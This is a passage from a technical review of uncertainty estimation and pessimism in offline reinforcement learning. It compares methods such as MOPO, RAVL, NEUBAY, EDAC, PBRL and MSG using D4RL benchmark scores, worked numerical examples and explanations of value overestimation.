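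Across all 15 datasets in this test, SUMO's rank correlation averaged 0.83, compared with 0.70 for MOPO's penalty and 0.71 for MOReL's. Leave-one-out divergence again did badly, at 0.14. Qiao and colleagues did not test the ensemble standard deviation or variance, the best penalties in the earlier study. On the exploited models in that study, the ensemble standard deviation beat MOPO's and MOReL's penalties by only 0.03 to 0.06, so SUMO would probably beat it too, but nobody has shown this directly.

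Qiao and colleagues also put SUMO into four existing methods and measured the average D4RL score over the same 15 datasets. AMOReL is their version of MOReL, which ends uncertain rollouts without a penalty, and MOBILE is a 2023 method that penalises disagreement about Bellman updates.

| Method | Original score | Score with SUMO | Datasets improved, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 59.7 | 69.3 | 11 |
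| AMOReL | 72.2 | 80.3 | 10 |
| MOReL | 70.7 | 75.1 | 10 |
| MOBILE | 85.6 | 88.2 | 9 |

The gain was smallest for MOBILE, which was already the strongest method, and every method did worse with SUMO on some datasets.

SUMO can detect an error that all the networks share if the predicted transition looks unlike anything in the data, because it does not depend on the networks disagreeing. But it also penalises accurate predictions far from the data, and Lu and colleagues consider such predictions a possible strength of model-based learning. The distance also depends on the units, so measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres makes it count a hundred times as much relative to the other variables, unless the designer rescales them all. With camera images, a small shift of the view can change almost every pixel, so the nearest recorded image may not show the most similar situation.

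## Whether the penalties help for the reason given

The reason given for penalising uncertainty in a dynamics model is that the model's errors can mislead the policy. If that is why the penalties work, an agent with a perfect model should do at least as well without a penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this prediction in simulation and found it badly wrong on most datasets.

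### Replacing the learned model with the true one

Most of these methods train the agent on short rollouts from recorded states, as MBPO does. Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself and kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. Networks that matched the simulator exactly would all make the same predictions, and they would predict no noise because the simulator is deterministic. With the true dynamics, every penalty is therefore zero, and methods that differ only in their penalty become the same algorithm.

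The table compares this algorithm with MOBILE, the strongest penalised method in Sims and colleagues' comparison, and with RAVL, the remedy they propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
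| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics. That is accurate for Walker2d and two of the Hopper datasets, but two of the three HalfCheetah scores barely changed. On Walker2d medium-expert, Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true dynamics, even though they retuned its λ.

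Researchers already knew that a more accurate model does not guarantee a better policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work reporting that one-step prediction accuracy need not correlate with the agent's performance. In the true-dynamics test, a perfectly accurate model made performance much worse.

### States at the edge of reach

Suppose the warehouse aisle has four positions in a row, A, B, C and D. At each step the robot either moves to the next position or waits. The dataset contains only position A, and rollouts last three steps. If the robot keeps moving, the rollout is A, B, C, D. If it waits once at the start, the rollout is A, A, B, C. The simulated data can therefore include a step that starts from C but never one that starts from D, because the robot can reach D only at the end of a rollout.

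Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state because some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout, but no policy can reach it earlier. Bellman updates use the critic's estimate for D to update its estimate for C, but they never update the estimate for D because no simulated step starts there.

Suppose every reward in the aisle is zero, so all the true values are zero, but the critic gives D a value of 50. With γ = 0.9, the updates raise C to 45, B to 40.5 and A to about 36.5, and the policy learns to head for D. An online agent would continue past D and find no reward. Model rollouts always stop at D, so more simulated data cannot correct the estimate, even though the model has predicted every step correctly.

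If the critic stored each estimate separately, the error at D would stay at 50. In a neural network, changing the weights to raise the estimate for C can also raise the estimate for D. If the estimate for D always rose to 1.2 times the estimate for C, each update would multiply the estimate for C by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and 300 updates would multiply it by about ten billion.

The same thing happens without a model when the critic wrongly assigns a high value to reversing out of the dock, an action missing from the data. Simulated rollouts solve that problem because the agent can try its own actions in the model. But short rollouts create a similar problem with states, because the agent never tries any action from the last state of a rollout.

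### Evidence for this explanation

When Sims and colleagues trained an agent in a learned model without a penalty, the critic's values grew beyond 10^10. With their discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward gives a value 100 times its size, so a value of 10^10 would require rewards of about 10^8 per step. The agent's rewards in the model stayed below 10. They averaged 3.96 per step on Walker2d medium-expert, the same as under the true dynamics, and were slightly lower than under the true dynamics on two other datasets.

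Rewards below 10 cannot add up to a return above 1,000, even in a model that predicts every state wrongly, so the critic's values were wrong even for the model it was trained on. The model might still have contributed by predicting impossible states, to which the critic assigns arbitrary values, but this cannot explain the failure under the true dynamics.

A smaller experiment tested the explanation more directly. The agent moved around a plane with exactly known dynamics, in rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. Then the policy began to aim for places it had not visited, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy moved towards an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone,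 which made up only 0.4% of the states used in training, the agent learned the task. This is strong evidence that these states caused the failure in that environment.

### RAVL: pessimism about values instead of dynamics

Reach-Aware Value Learning, or RAVL, removes the dynamics penalty and trains an ensemble of critics. In the Bellman update, it uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

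target = reward + γ × lowest estimate among the critics

If three critics give D values of 50, 10 and −5, the target for C is 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, and training no longer steers the policy towards D. At A, B and C the critics all train towards the same targets, so they should roughly agree, and taking the lowest value should change little. RAVL used ten critics on all but one dataset and added a term that keeps their estimates from becoming too similar. RAVL still depends on an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, in this case uncertainty about values. If every critic gave D a value of 50, taking the lowest would not help.

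With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 on the twelve D4RL datasets for simulated robots, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 70.3 for MOPO. It kept its performance with the true dynamics, as the table shows. Part of this robustness may come from tuning, because Sims and colleagues chose a new weight for RAVL's extra term when they switched to the true dynamics. The penalised methods could not be tuned in the same way, because their penalty is zero under the true dynamics and changing λ has no effect.

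A dynamics penalty can protect against the same problem by accident, because states at the edge of reach tend to lie far from the data, where the networks also tend to disagree. If the step from C to D carries a penalty of 60, the target for C falls from 45 to −15, and the policy stays away. Sims and colleagues conclude that this is mainly how existing penalties work on D4RL. In support, they report correlations between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics of 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. These correlations are modest. Even in the Hopper result, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so the true-dynamics test is better evidence.

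A good final score for a penalised method is therefore not evidence that its uncertainty estimate was good. With the true dynamics, the correct estimate of the model's uncertainty is zero, and an agent using that estimate scored below 8 on all three Walker2d datasets. A much worse estimate could have scored well if it happened to be high near the edge. This may also help explain why Lu and colleagues' search sometimes chose a penalty that followed the model's errors less closely than others did.

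### Where model errors still matter

The argument concerns rollouts that stop early, and RAVL's lasted one or five steps. The test helps find a cause but is not a realistic use of a simulator, because nobody with a perfect model would stop so soon. Its result may also have little bearing on MOReL, whose rollouts can last up to 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, discounting over 500 steps shrinks an error in the value at the end of a rollout to less than 1% of its size.

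Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the edge-of-reach problem dominates on the main benchmarks because learned models are highly accurate there, and that other tasks may combine it with model error. This combination is suggested by their own tests on camera images, where they kept a dynamics penalty with λ = 10 alongside the ensemble of critics because it performed better than λ = 0.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) compared critics' estimates with returns in the real environment, and found a pronounced mismatch between imagined and real rollouts for agents trained offline. It attributes the mismatch to the lack of new data to correct the agent. Model error is probably part of the cause, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap between estimated and real returns comes from the model and how much from the critic. The overestimation seemed to do less harm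 on one task, in which a four-legged robot runs using camera images as input.

### Maximising the average over plausible models

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether an offline agent needs to be pessimistic. A pessimistic agent prepares for the worst model that fits the data, or something close to it. Their Bayesian method, NEUBAY, instead treats an ensemble as a sample of plausible environments and maximises the average return across them. The policy has a memory, so after deployment it can infer from experience which kind of environment it is in and adapt.

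Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two slot machines, or arms. One arm has a 50% chance of paying 1, and all 1,000 plays in the dataset are of this arm. They trained an ensemble to predict the payouts, and its disagreement was about ten times as large for the untried arm as for the other.

Suppose the ensemble predicts an average payout of 0.5 for the seen arm and 0.7 for the unseen one, with disagreements of 0.03 and 0.3. With a penalty of λ times the disagreement, the agent compares 0.5 − 0.03λ with 0.7 − 0.3λ, so for any λ above about 0.74 it chooses the seen arm. It makes this choice on every play, whether the unseen arm pays 1% of the time or 99%, because the penalty depends only on the dataset.

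An agent with a memory can find out whether the unseen arm is better. Suppose that arm is equally likely to pay 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent has 100 plays. Always playing the seen arm earns 50 on average. If the agent instead tries the unseen arm ten times, it will almost certainly learn which case it faces. In the good case it stays with that arm and earns about 90. In the bad case it returns to the seen arm and earns about 46, with 1 from the trials and 45 from the remaining plays. That is 4 less than always playing the seen arm, but the average over both cases is 68. An agent without a memory would gain nothing by trying the unseen arm, because it could not act on the result.

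Experiments showed the same pattern when Ni and colleagues varied the unseen arm's true payout rate from 1% to 99%. The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the heavily penalised agent when the unseen arm was the worse arm, but clearly better when it was the better arm. They also prove that the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin on some datasets, but the proof does not show how common such datasets are.

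The bandit example favours exploration because a bad play loses at most one unit and the agent can always switch back. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing the penalty back where safety is critical.

### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

Without a penalty, NEUBAY has no explicit protection against inflated values at the end of a rollout. Its main defence is to make the rollouts longer. Applying the Bellman update backwards along a rollout of H steps gives the first step a target of

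r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H × estimated value at the end

The rewards in the target come from the model, and the last term comes from the critic. If the critic overestimates the final value by 50 and γ = 0.99, about 47.5 of that error reaches the start of a five-step rollout, compared with about 26 for 64 steps and 0.3 for 512. Longer rollouts therefore make the target depend less on the critic and more on the model's rewards. This helps only if those rewards are still accurate late in the rollout.

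CBOP, an earlier method introduced in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022), combines targets from rollouts of different lengths and gives longer ones more weight as the model becomes more accurate, but it still uses a pessimistic estimate. In the online learning experiments of *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022), agents that used the true dynamics to compute their targets gained little from rollouts longer than about 10 steps. With learned models, rollouts longer than three to five steps lowered performance on all but one task. An online critic may need long rollouts less because real experience corrects its estimates.

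Short rollouts can also fail without a critic. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that used an exact simulator of a robot hand but planned only five steps ahead. It failed to reach distant goals, and longer rollouts reduced the problem. The planner scored plans by their distance from the goal, so its failure came from the short horizon and not from an inflated value.

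To keep long rollouts usable, NEUBAY trains 128 networks and keeps the best 100. It uses a single network for each whole rollout, so that the policy can use its memory to learn about one consistent world. It also normalises the networks' internal signals, because without this the predicted states in one HalfCheetah test diverged after about 10 steps.

### Where penalised methods remain better

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. These included NeoRL, which uses similar robots to D4RL but less varied data; Adroit, in which a robot arm handles objects; and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal. NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven datasets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. On every benchmark, its average was lower than that of the best penalised or otherwise pessimistic method in the comparison. For Adroit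 and AntMaze, the comparison covers only model-based methods.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL simulated robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the type of data. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets from poor policies, as the bandit example would suggest, and on five of the seven from better policies that covered a moderate range of behaviour. It was among the best on only three of the 15 datasets with narrow coverage. One reason may be that these narrow datasets already contain good actions, so the agent has less to gain from trying others, and that the ensemble has less evidence about the effects of those other actions.

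Adding a penalty to NEUBAY helped on some of these datasets. It raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper medium, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on an Adroit dataset of human demonstrations with a pen. Each dataset needed a different λ, so λ again had to be tuned. Across the D4RL robots, a small penalty (λ = 0.2) left the average almost unchanged at 80.4, while λ = 5 reduced it to 57.4. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, even λ = 0.04 cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. These comparisons somewhat favour the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for it in the real environment, separately for each dataset.

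### Using disagreement only to stop

NEUBAY drops the uncertainty penalty but still ends a rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold. Ni and colleagues set this threshold to the largest disagreement in the dataset, and Kidambi and colleagues' best threshold for MOReL on Hopper was also the largest disagreement in its dataset. When a rollout stops, NEUBAY's critic still estimates the value of the last state, whereas MOReL sends the agent to a dead end. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of NEUBAY's rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

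Lower thresholds did much worse. The table gives the average scores with the threshold set at the largest disagreement in the dataset or at a lower percentile. For Adroit and AntMaze, the averages include only datasets on which NEUBAY scored above zero.

| Benchmark | Largest | 99.9th percentile | 99th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL simulated robots | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
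| NeoRL | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

Lowering the percentile slightly can make rollouts much shorter. If each simulated step were an independent draw from the dataset, a rollout would last about 1,000 steps on average with the 99.9th percentile, 100 with the 99th and 10 with the 90th. At the lowest threshold, scores fell to nearly zero on 16 datasets, and the critic's values were far above the agent's actual returns. The edge-of-reach explanation predicts this failure for short rollouts without a penalty.

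Disagreement does not have to be as accurate for stopping rollouts as it does for a penalty, because it only has to be higher where the model has become unreliable. Multiplying every disagreement by ten would also multiply the threshold by ten, so the rollouts would not change. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the accumulated prediction error. But an error that all the networks share would not stop a rollout, and a long rollout gives the policy many steps in which to exploit it. The threshold test also does not show how much the choice of stopping point matters, because lower thresholds also shorten the rollouts. A comparison with rollouts of the same length that stop at random would separate the two effects.

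Ni and colleagues also describe ADM-v2, a 2026 method that runs its model for whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and does use a penalty. Long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could lower performance when the penalty was weak. This fits Lu and colleagues' earlier finding that long rollouts work if the penalty is large enough. Without a strong penalty, rollouts seem to need to be long enough to limit the critic's errors but short enough that the model's own errors don't dominate.

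## Pessimism from ensembles and dropout in the value function

RAVL replaced pessimism about the dynamics with pessimism about values. Many offline methods have no dynamics model and train a critic on recorded transitions alone, so the critic is the main place to apply pessimism. These methods estimate the critic's uncertainty from the disagreement among several critics or from dropout.

### Why an offline critic overestimates

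As in the dock example, a Bellman update can use the critic's estimate for an action missing from the data. Because the policy favours the actions with the highest estimates, random errors are enough to cause overestimation. Suppose the robot can take ten unfamiliar actions in some state, all worth 0, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 7.7, and with γ = 0.9 the update passes about 6.9 of this on to the previous state.

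### Lower confidence bounds and minimums

A lower confidence bound is the critics' mean estimate minus k times their standard deviation. In the dock example, suppose four critics give the following estimates.

| | Unloading | Reversing |
|---|---|---|
| The four estimates | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 2, 14, 26, 38 |
| Mean | 10 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 | 13.4 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 9.3 | 6.6 |
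| Minimum | 9 | 2 |
| True value | 10 | −5 |

An agent that uses the mean reverses and hits the shelf. An agent that subtracts one standard deviation or uses the lowest estimate unloads instead. Both pessimistic estimates for reversing are still too high, but they are lower than the corresponding estimates for unloading. An agent that subtracts k standard deviations would still reverse if k were below about 0.79.

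Online algorithms already used the lower of two critics' estimates to limit overestimation. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, pointed out that the minimum over N critics acts as a lower confidence bound. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, then

expected minimum ≈ mean − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)) × standard deviation

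where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The next table gives exact values of this multiple, and applies them to the means and standard deviations from the dock.

| Critics | Standard deviations below the mean | Expected minimum, unloading | Expected minimum, reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8.9 | −0.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.4 | −10.1 |
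| 500 | 3.04 | 7.9 | −20.7 |

Adding critics lowers the estimate much more for the action they disagree about than for the familiar one. But the number of standard deviations subtracted grows slowly. Going from 10 critics to 500 only doubles it, and by the approximate formula, reaching four would take about 19,000 critics. A designer who uses the mean and standard deviation can subtract four standard deviations with four critics, although four critics give only a rough estimate of the spread.

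### SAC-N and EDAC

SAC-N is soft actor-critic with N critics instead of two. All the critics train towards the same target, which uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state and action. The policy learns to maximise the lowest estimate, and only this use of the minimum keeps it close to the data. With ten critics on HalfCheetah medium, An and colleagues found that the minimum lay much further below the mean for random actions than for actions from the policy that collected the data. This difference grew as they added critics.

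They tested SAC-N on 18 D4RL datasets for simulated robots. The table compares it with ordinary soft actor-critic, CQL and EDAC. CQL, a 2020 method, lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without estimating uncertainty, and EDAC is their improved version of SAC-N. The computing requirements are for Hopper medium, where SAC-N used 500 critics. An epoch is 1,000 training steps.

| Method | Average score | Seconds per epoch | GPU memory (GB) |
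|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 16.2 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 30.8 | 1.8 |

SAC-N needed five or fewer critics on the datasets that record a policy's whole training history, which contain many different actions. On the other Hopper datasets it needed 200 to 500, while EDAC needed fewer than 50. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often needing a large ensemble to perform stably.

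An and colleagues traced the problem to critics whose estimates all change in the same way when the action changes. Suppose three critics all value a recorded action at 10, and their estimates rise by 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for each unit that the action moves away from it. Two units away, they estimate 19.8, 20.0 and 20.2, so taking the minimum hardly penalises the action. If their slopes were −5, 0 and 5, they would estimate 0, 10 and 20, and the minimum would be 0.

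An action usually has several components, such as speed and steering, so each critic has a gradient that gives its slope in every direction. The critics can disagree about speed while agreeing about steering, and the policy will then exploit errors in the steering direction. An and colleagues prove a bound for gradients of length 1. If the cosine similarity of every pair of gradients is at least 1 − ε, there is some direction in which the variance of the estimates, k units from the recorded action, is at most

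k² × ε × (N − 1) / (N × number of action components)

With ten critics, three action components and a similarity of at least 0.97, the standard deviation one unit away is at most 0.095, although the value could change by up to 1 over that distance. On Hopper medium, SAC-N performed worse when its critics' gradients were more closely aligned.

EDAC adds a term to the critics' loss that penalises similarity between their gradients at recorded actions. The critics' estimates then agree at those actions but diverge quickly around them, so fewer critics are needed to produce a large enough penalty. An and colleagues wanted to increase the disagreement in the direction where it is smallest, but this took too much computation, so they increase the total over all directions. The total can be high even when one direction has no disagreement. If half the critics' gradients point towards higher speed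 and half towards lower speed, the total is at its maximum, but the critics' estimates still agree when only the steering changes.

The added term made a large difference on an Adroit task in which a robot hand reorients a pen, with only 5,000 transitions from human demonstrations. SAC-N scored 9.5 and EDAC scored 52.1. Plain imitation scored 25.8, and CQL had a published score of 55.8.

EDAC still needs enough critics. In a table in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024), EDAC with ten critics averages 71.2 on 15 of these datasets, compared with 82.9 on the same 15 in An and colleagues' own results. Ten critics were enough on Hopper medium, where EDAC scored 103.6, but on Walker2d expert it averaged 57.8 with a standard deviation of 55.7, which suggests that some runs failed completely.

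### PBRL: penalising sampled actions

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PBRL, which trains K critics and uses the standard deviation of their estimates as the uncertainty U. Each critic has its own target:

target for critic i = reward + γ × (critic i's estimate for the next state and action − β × U there)

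The penalty applies to the next action because the policy chooses it. Penalising the recorded action would have little effect, since the critics mostly agree on its value.

Bai and colleagues found that this penalty alone did not control the critics' estimates for unfamiliar actions. The target uses those estimates, but no training example corrects them. PBRL therefore adds examples that pair a state from the data with an action from the current policy, and trains each critic towards its own estimate for that pair minus a second weight times U. No real reward or next state is available for such an action, so this target contains neither.

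For reversing, the four critics estimated 2, 14, 26 and 38, with a standard deviation of 13.4. With a weight of 1, their new targets are −11.4, 0.6, 12.6 and 24.6. In practice, PBRL replaces negative targets with 0 to keep early training stable. Without that limit, every target falls by the same amount, so the disagreement remains and the next update lowers the estimates again. An action close to the data, where the critics almost agree, keeps nearly all of its estimated value.

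The second weight is high early in training, when both the values and the uncertainty estimates are poor, and then falls. Bai and colleagues relate the penalty to a theoretical result for problems in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. In such problems, the critics' standard deviation estimates a penalty that other researchers had already proved adequate and that shrinks as similar transitions accumulate. Deep critics do not satisfy these assumptions, and Bai and colleagues added the sampled actions partly because neural networks extrapolate less reliably than linear models.

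In Nguyen and colleagues' table, PBRL averages 74.4 on the 15 datasets, compared with 67.4 for CQL. PBRL takes 103 seconds per epoch on Hopper medium, against 32 for CQL on the same hardware, partly because it trains separate networks on additional examples.

### Weighting updates by dropout variance

Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the critic's uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Their method, UWAC, does not subtract the uncertainty from the value. It makes the critic learn less from uncertain targets by multiplying the squared error of each Bellman update by

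β / variance of the target under dropout

With β = 0.8, UWAC gives a target with a variance of 0.8 a weight of 1, and one with a variance of 16 a weight of 0.05. It estimates the variance from 100 passes through the network and caps the inverse of the variance at 1.5. It weights the policy's updates similarly. UWAC does not rely on dropout alone, because it builds on BEAR, a 2019 method that keeps the policy close to the actions in the data.

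Wu and colleagues first tested whether dropout detects missing data. They recorded a trained agent landing a simulated spacecraft, removed all positions on one side of the landing area, and trained a critic on the rest. The critic's uncertainty was higher on the side without data. On the Walker2d expert dataset, the dropout variance separated recorded actions from random ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.845.

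These results look better than those of Djupskås and colleagues, who found that dropout's uncertainty stayed flat across a gap in the data. The landing test removed a whole side, so the critic had to extrapolate rather than interpolate between familiar regions. The earlier carbon dioxide example also suggested that dropout can work for extrapolation.

In Wu and colleagues' own comparison, UWAC averaged 73.7 and BEAR 53.5 on 15 D4RL datasets for simulated robots. On the human demonstrations for the pen task, UWAC scored 65.0 and BEAR −1.0. On several Adroit datasets, BEAR's returns peaked early and then fell as the critic's targets rose far above the agent's actual returns. UWAC's values stayed reasonable and its performance kept improving.

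Later scores are much lower. Nguyen and colleagues list averages of 50.4 for UWAC and 38.8 for BEAR on the second version of the datasets. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, UWAC's score falls from 127.4 to 42.7. UWAC also trails PBRL and EDAC in the same table. Changes to the datasets may explain part of the drop, but the original scores are not a reliable guide to how UWAC would perform now.

The methods also use their uncertainty estimates differently, so that does not show that dropout is worse than an ensemble. Wu and colleagues made a more direct comparison on Adroit by replacing dropout in UWAC with an ensemble of critics. The two versions performed very similarly, and both beat BEAR.

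The weighting seems to matter, since dropout without it performed worse than BEAR. But it might help by slowing down a critic whose values are growing out of control, even if dropout cannot tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. In the nine-weight example, the dropout spread was always a third of the prediction. If the same were true of a critic, a tenfold increase in a value would raise its variance a hundredfold and cut its weight to a hundredth. Weighting updates by the size of the value alone would test this explanation.

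### Why a shared target can undo the pessimism

The critics in SAC-N and EDAC all train towards one pessimistic target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that this can make the final estimate optimistic. They compare it with independent targets, where each critic uses only its own estimate for the next action and the agent subtracts the standard deviation once, when it evaluates an action for the policy. Their argument, for very wide networks and a fixed policy, runs as follows:

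1. The critics start as different random functions. Training makes them fit their targets at recorded actions, but some of the random differences remain at other actions.
2. With independent targets, each critic's remaining error enters its own later targets. The critics drift apart wherever the policy is heading for unfamiliar territory, so their spread reflects uncertainty about the whole path. A standard deviation is never negative, so subtracting it never raises an estimate.
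3. With a shared target, every critic receives the same number, and the errors from later steps no longer separate them. Pessimism about later steps can reach earlier estimates only through the penalty inside the target.
4. A network's estimate for an unfamiliar action is a weighted combination of the training targets, and some of the weights can be negative. Lowering one target then raises the estimate elsewhere, possibly by more than the penalty subtracted there.

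Pessimism can raise the value estimate for an action. Suppose the critics share a target, γ = 0.9, and their remaining errors have a standard deviation of 1 at action A and 5 at action B. A recorded transition leads to B, and raising its target by 1 lowers the estimate for A by 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation at B lowers that target by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which raises the estimate for A by 2.25. After subtracting A's own standard deviation of 1, the estimate is still 1.25 higher than it would have been without pessimism.

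With independent targets, the errors A inherits from B have a standard deviation of 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 2.25. If they are uncorrelated with A's own errors, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 2.25²) ≈ 2.46, and the agent subtracts all of it.

To check that this can happen, Ghasemipour and colleagues generated small random datasets and calculated the shared penalty for linear critics. They ran 1,000 simulations, excluded those in which the values might diverge, and found that 221 had a negative penalty for at least one state and action. The datasets had only 25 transitions each and no useful structure, so this count is weak evidence of how often negative penalties occur on real tasks.

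PBRL combines elements of the two designs. Each critic's target uses that critic's own estimate, which preserves the spread, but it also includes the common penalty, which could still raise an estimate elsewhere. Ghasemipour and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Independent targets in practice

Ghasemipour and colleagues propose MSG, which trains independent critics and subtracts four or eight standard deviations from the mean of their value estimates. MSG can also add a CQL-style term that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. They found this term useful for narrow datasets and for robots such as Hopper, where small deviations can harm performance.

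The clearest gains came on AntMaze, where the robot has to combine parts of different recorded paths to reach a distant goal. The table compares MSG with the published results of IQL, which learns values only from recorded actions.

| AntMaze dataset | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
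| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

On the large "play" dataset, the best version with 64 critics did not use the CQL-style term, so the ensemble provided all the pessimism. As in other studies, the researchers chose settings by their scores in the real environment.

They then changed only the targets, which took two lines of code. On AntMaze, a shared lower confidence bound and a shared minimum both failed completely with either four or 64 critics. The results were less clear on the simulated running robots. With four critics, the shared minimum did about as well as MSG, while the shared lower confidence bound did worse than a single critic. With 64 critics, the shared minimum lost performance on seven of 12 datasets, while MSG did not.

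Ghasemipour and colleagues' conclusion that shared targets are "fundamentally ill-formed" goes further than the evidence. SAC-N and EDAC use a shared minimum and score well on the running robots, including with hundreds of critics on Hopper. Their designers tuned the number of critics to the task, which may have kept the pessimism at a workable level. The experiments do establish that a good score on these robots does not guarantee that a shared target will work on a task like AntMaze.

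Besides accidental optimism, excessive pessimism may have contributed to the AntMaze failures. A shared target can be too pessimistic because it subtracts a penalty at every step. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step can add up to 10. With independent critics, errors of that size partly cancel if they are unrelated across steps, and their total has a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The difference would matter most where the reward is many steps away, as in AntMaze.

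### Critics that share parameters

Independent networks are expensive. MSG with 64 critics trained at 0.11 times the speed of a single critic with the CQL-style term. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three designs from supervised learning in which the critics share most of their weights:

- A multi-head network has one shared body and a separate output for each critic.
- A multi-input, multi-output network receives several copies of the input together and returns one estimate for each copy.
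- A Batch Ensemble gives all critics the same weight matrices but lets each critic rescale them with its own vectors.

With 64 critics, their relative speeds were 0.88, 0.61 and 0.29. On the running robots, with four critics, the three designs were competitive with other methods, and Batch Ensembles did best. On AntMaze, all three failed for most settings, whether they used four critics or 64. Sharing weights probably makes the critics extrapolate more alike, which would reduce their disagreement where the agent needs it, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

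Nguyen and colleagues' rank-one critic, published in 2024 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, appears to contradict this result. They report state-of-the-art scores from critics that share almost all their weights. Each layer has one shared matrix W, and critic i has two vectors of its own, vᵢ and sᵢ. The critic multiplies each entry of W by the matching entries of its vectors, so an entry of 2 with vector entries 1 and −1 becomes −2. The vectors start as random +1s and −1s, so the critics begin with different functions.

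A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, so ten separate critics need 655,360. Ten rank-one critics share one set of weights and add 512 each, for a total of 70,656. On Hopper medium, the whole method took 17.8 seconds per epoch, about a sixth of PBRL's time. Part of the time saved comes from updating the policy only once for every two updates of the critics.

The rank-one critic averaged 83.6 on the 15 datasets, well above the 71.2 for EDAC with ten critics but only slightly above the 82.9 for EDAC with the number of critics its designers chose. It seems to match EDAC with fewer computational resources. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned the number of critics, between 2 and 20, and their tests on Walker2d medium-expert show how much that choice matters.

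| Critics | Score | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
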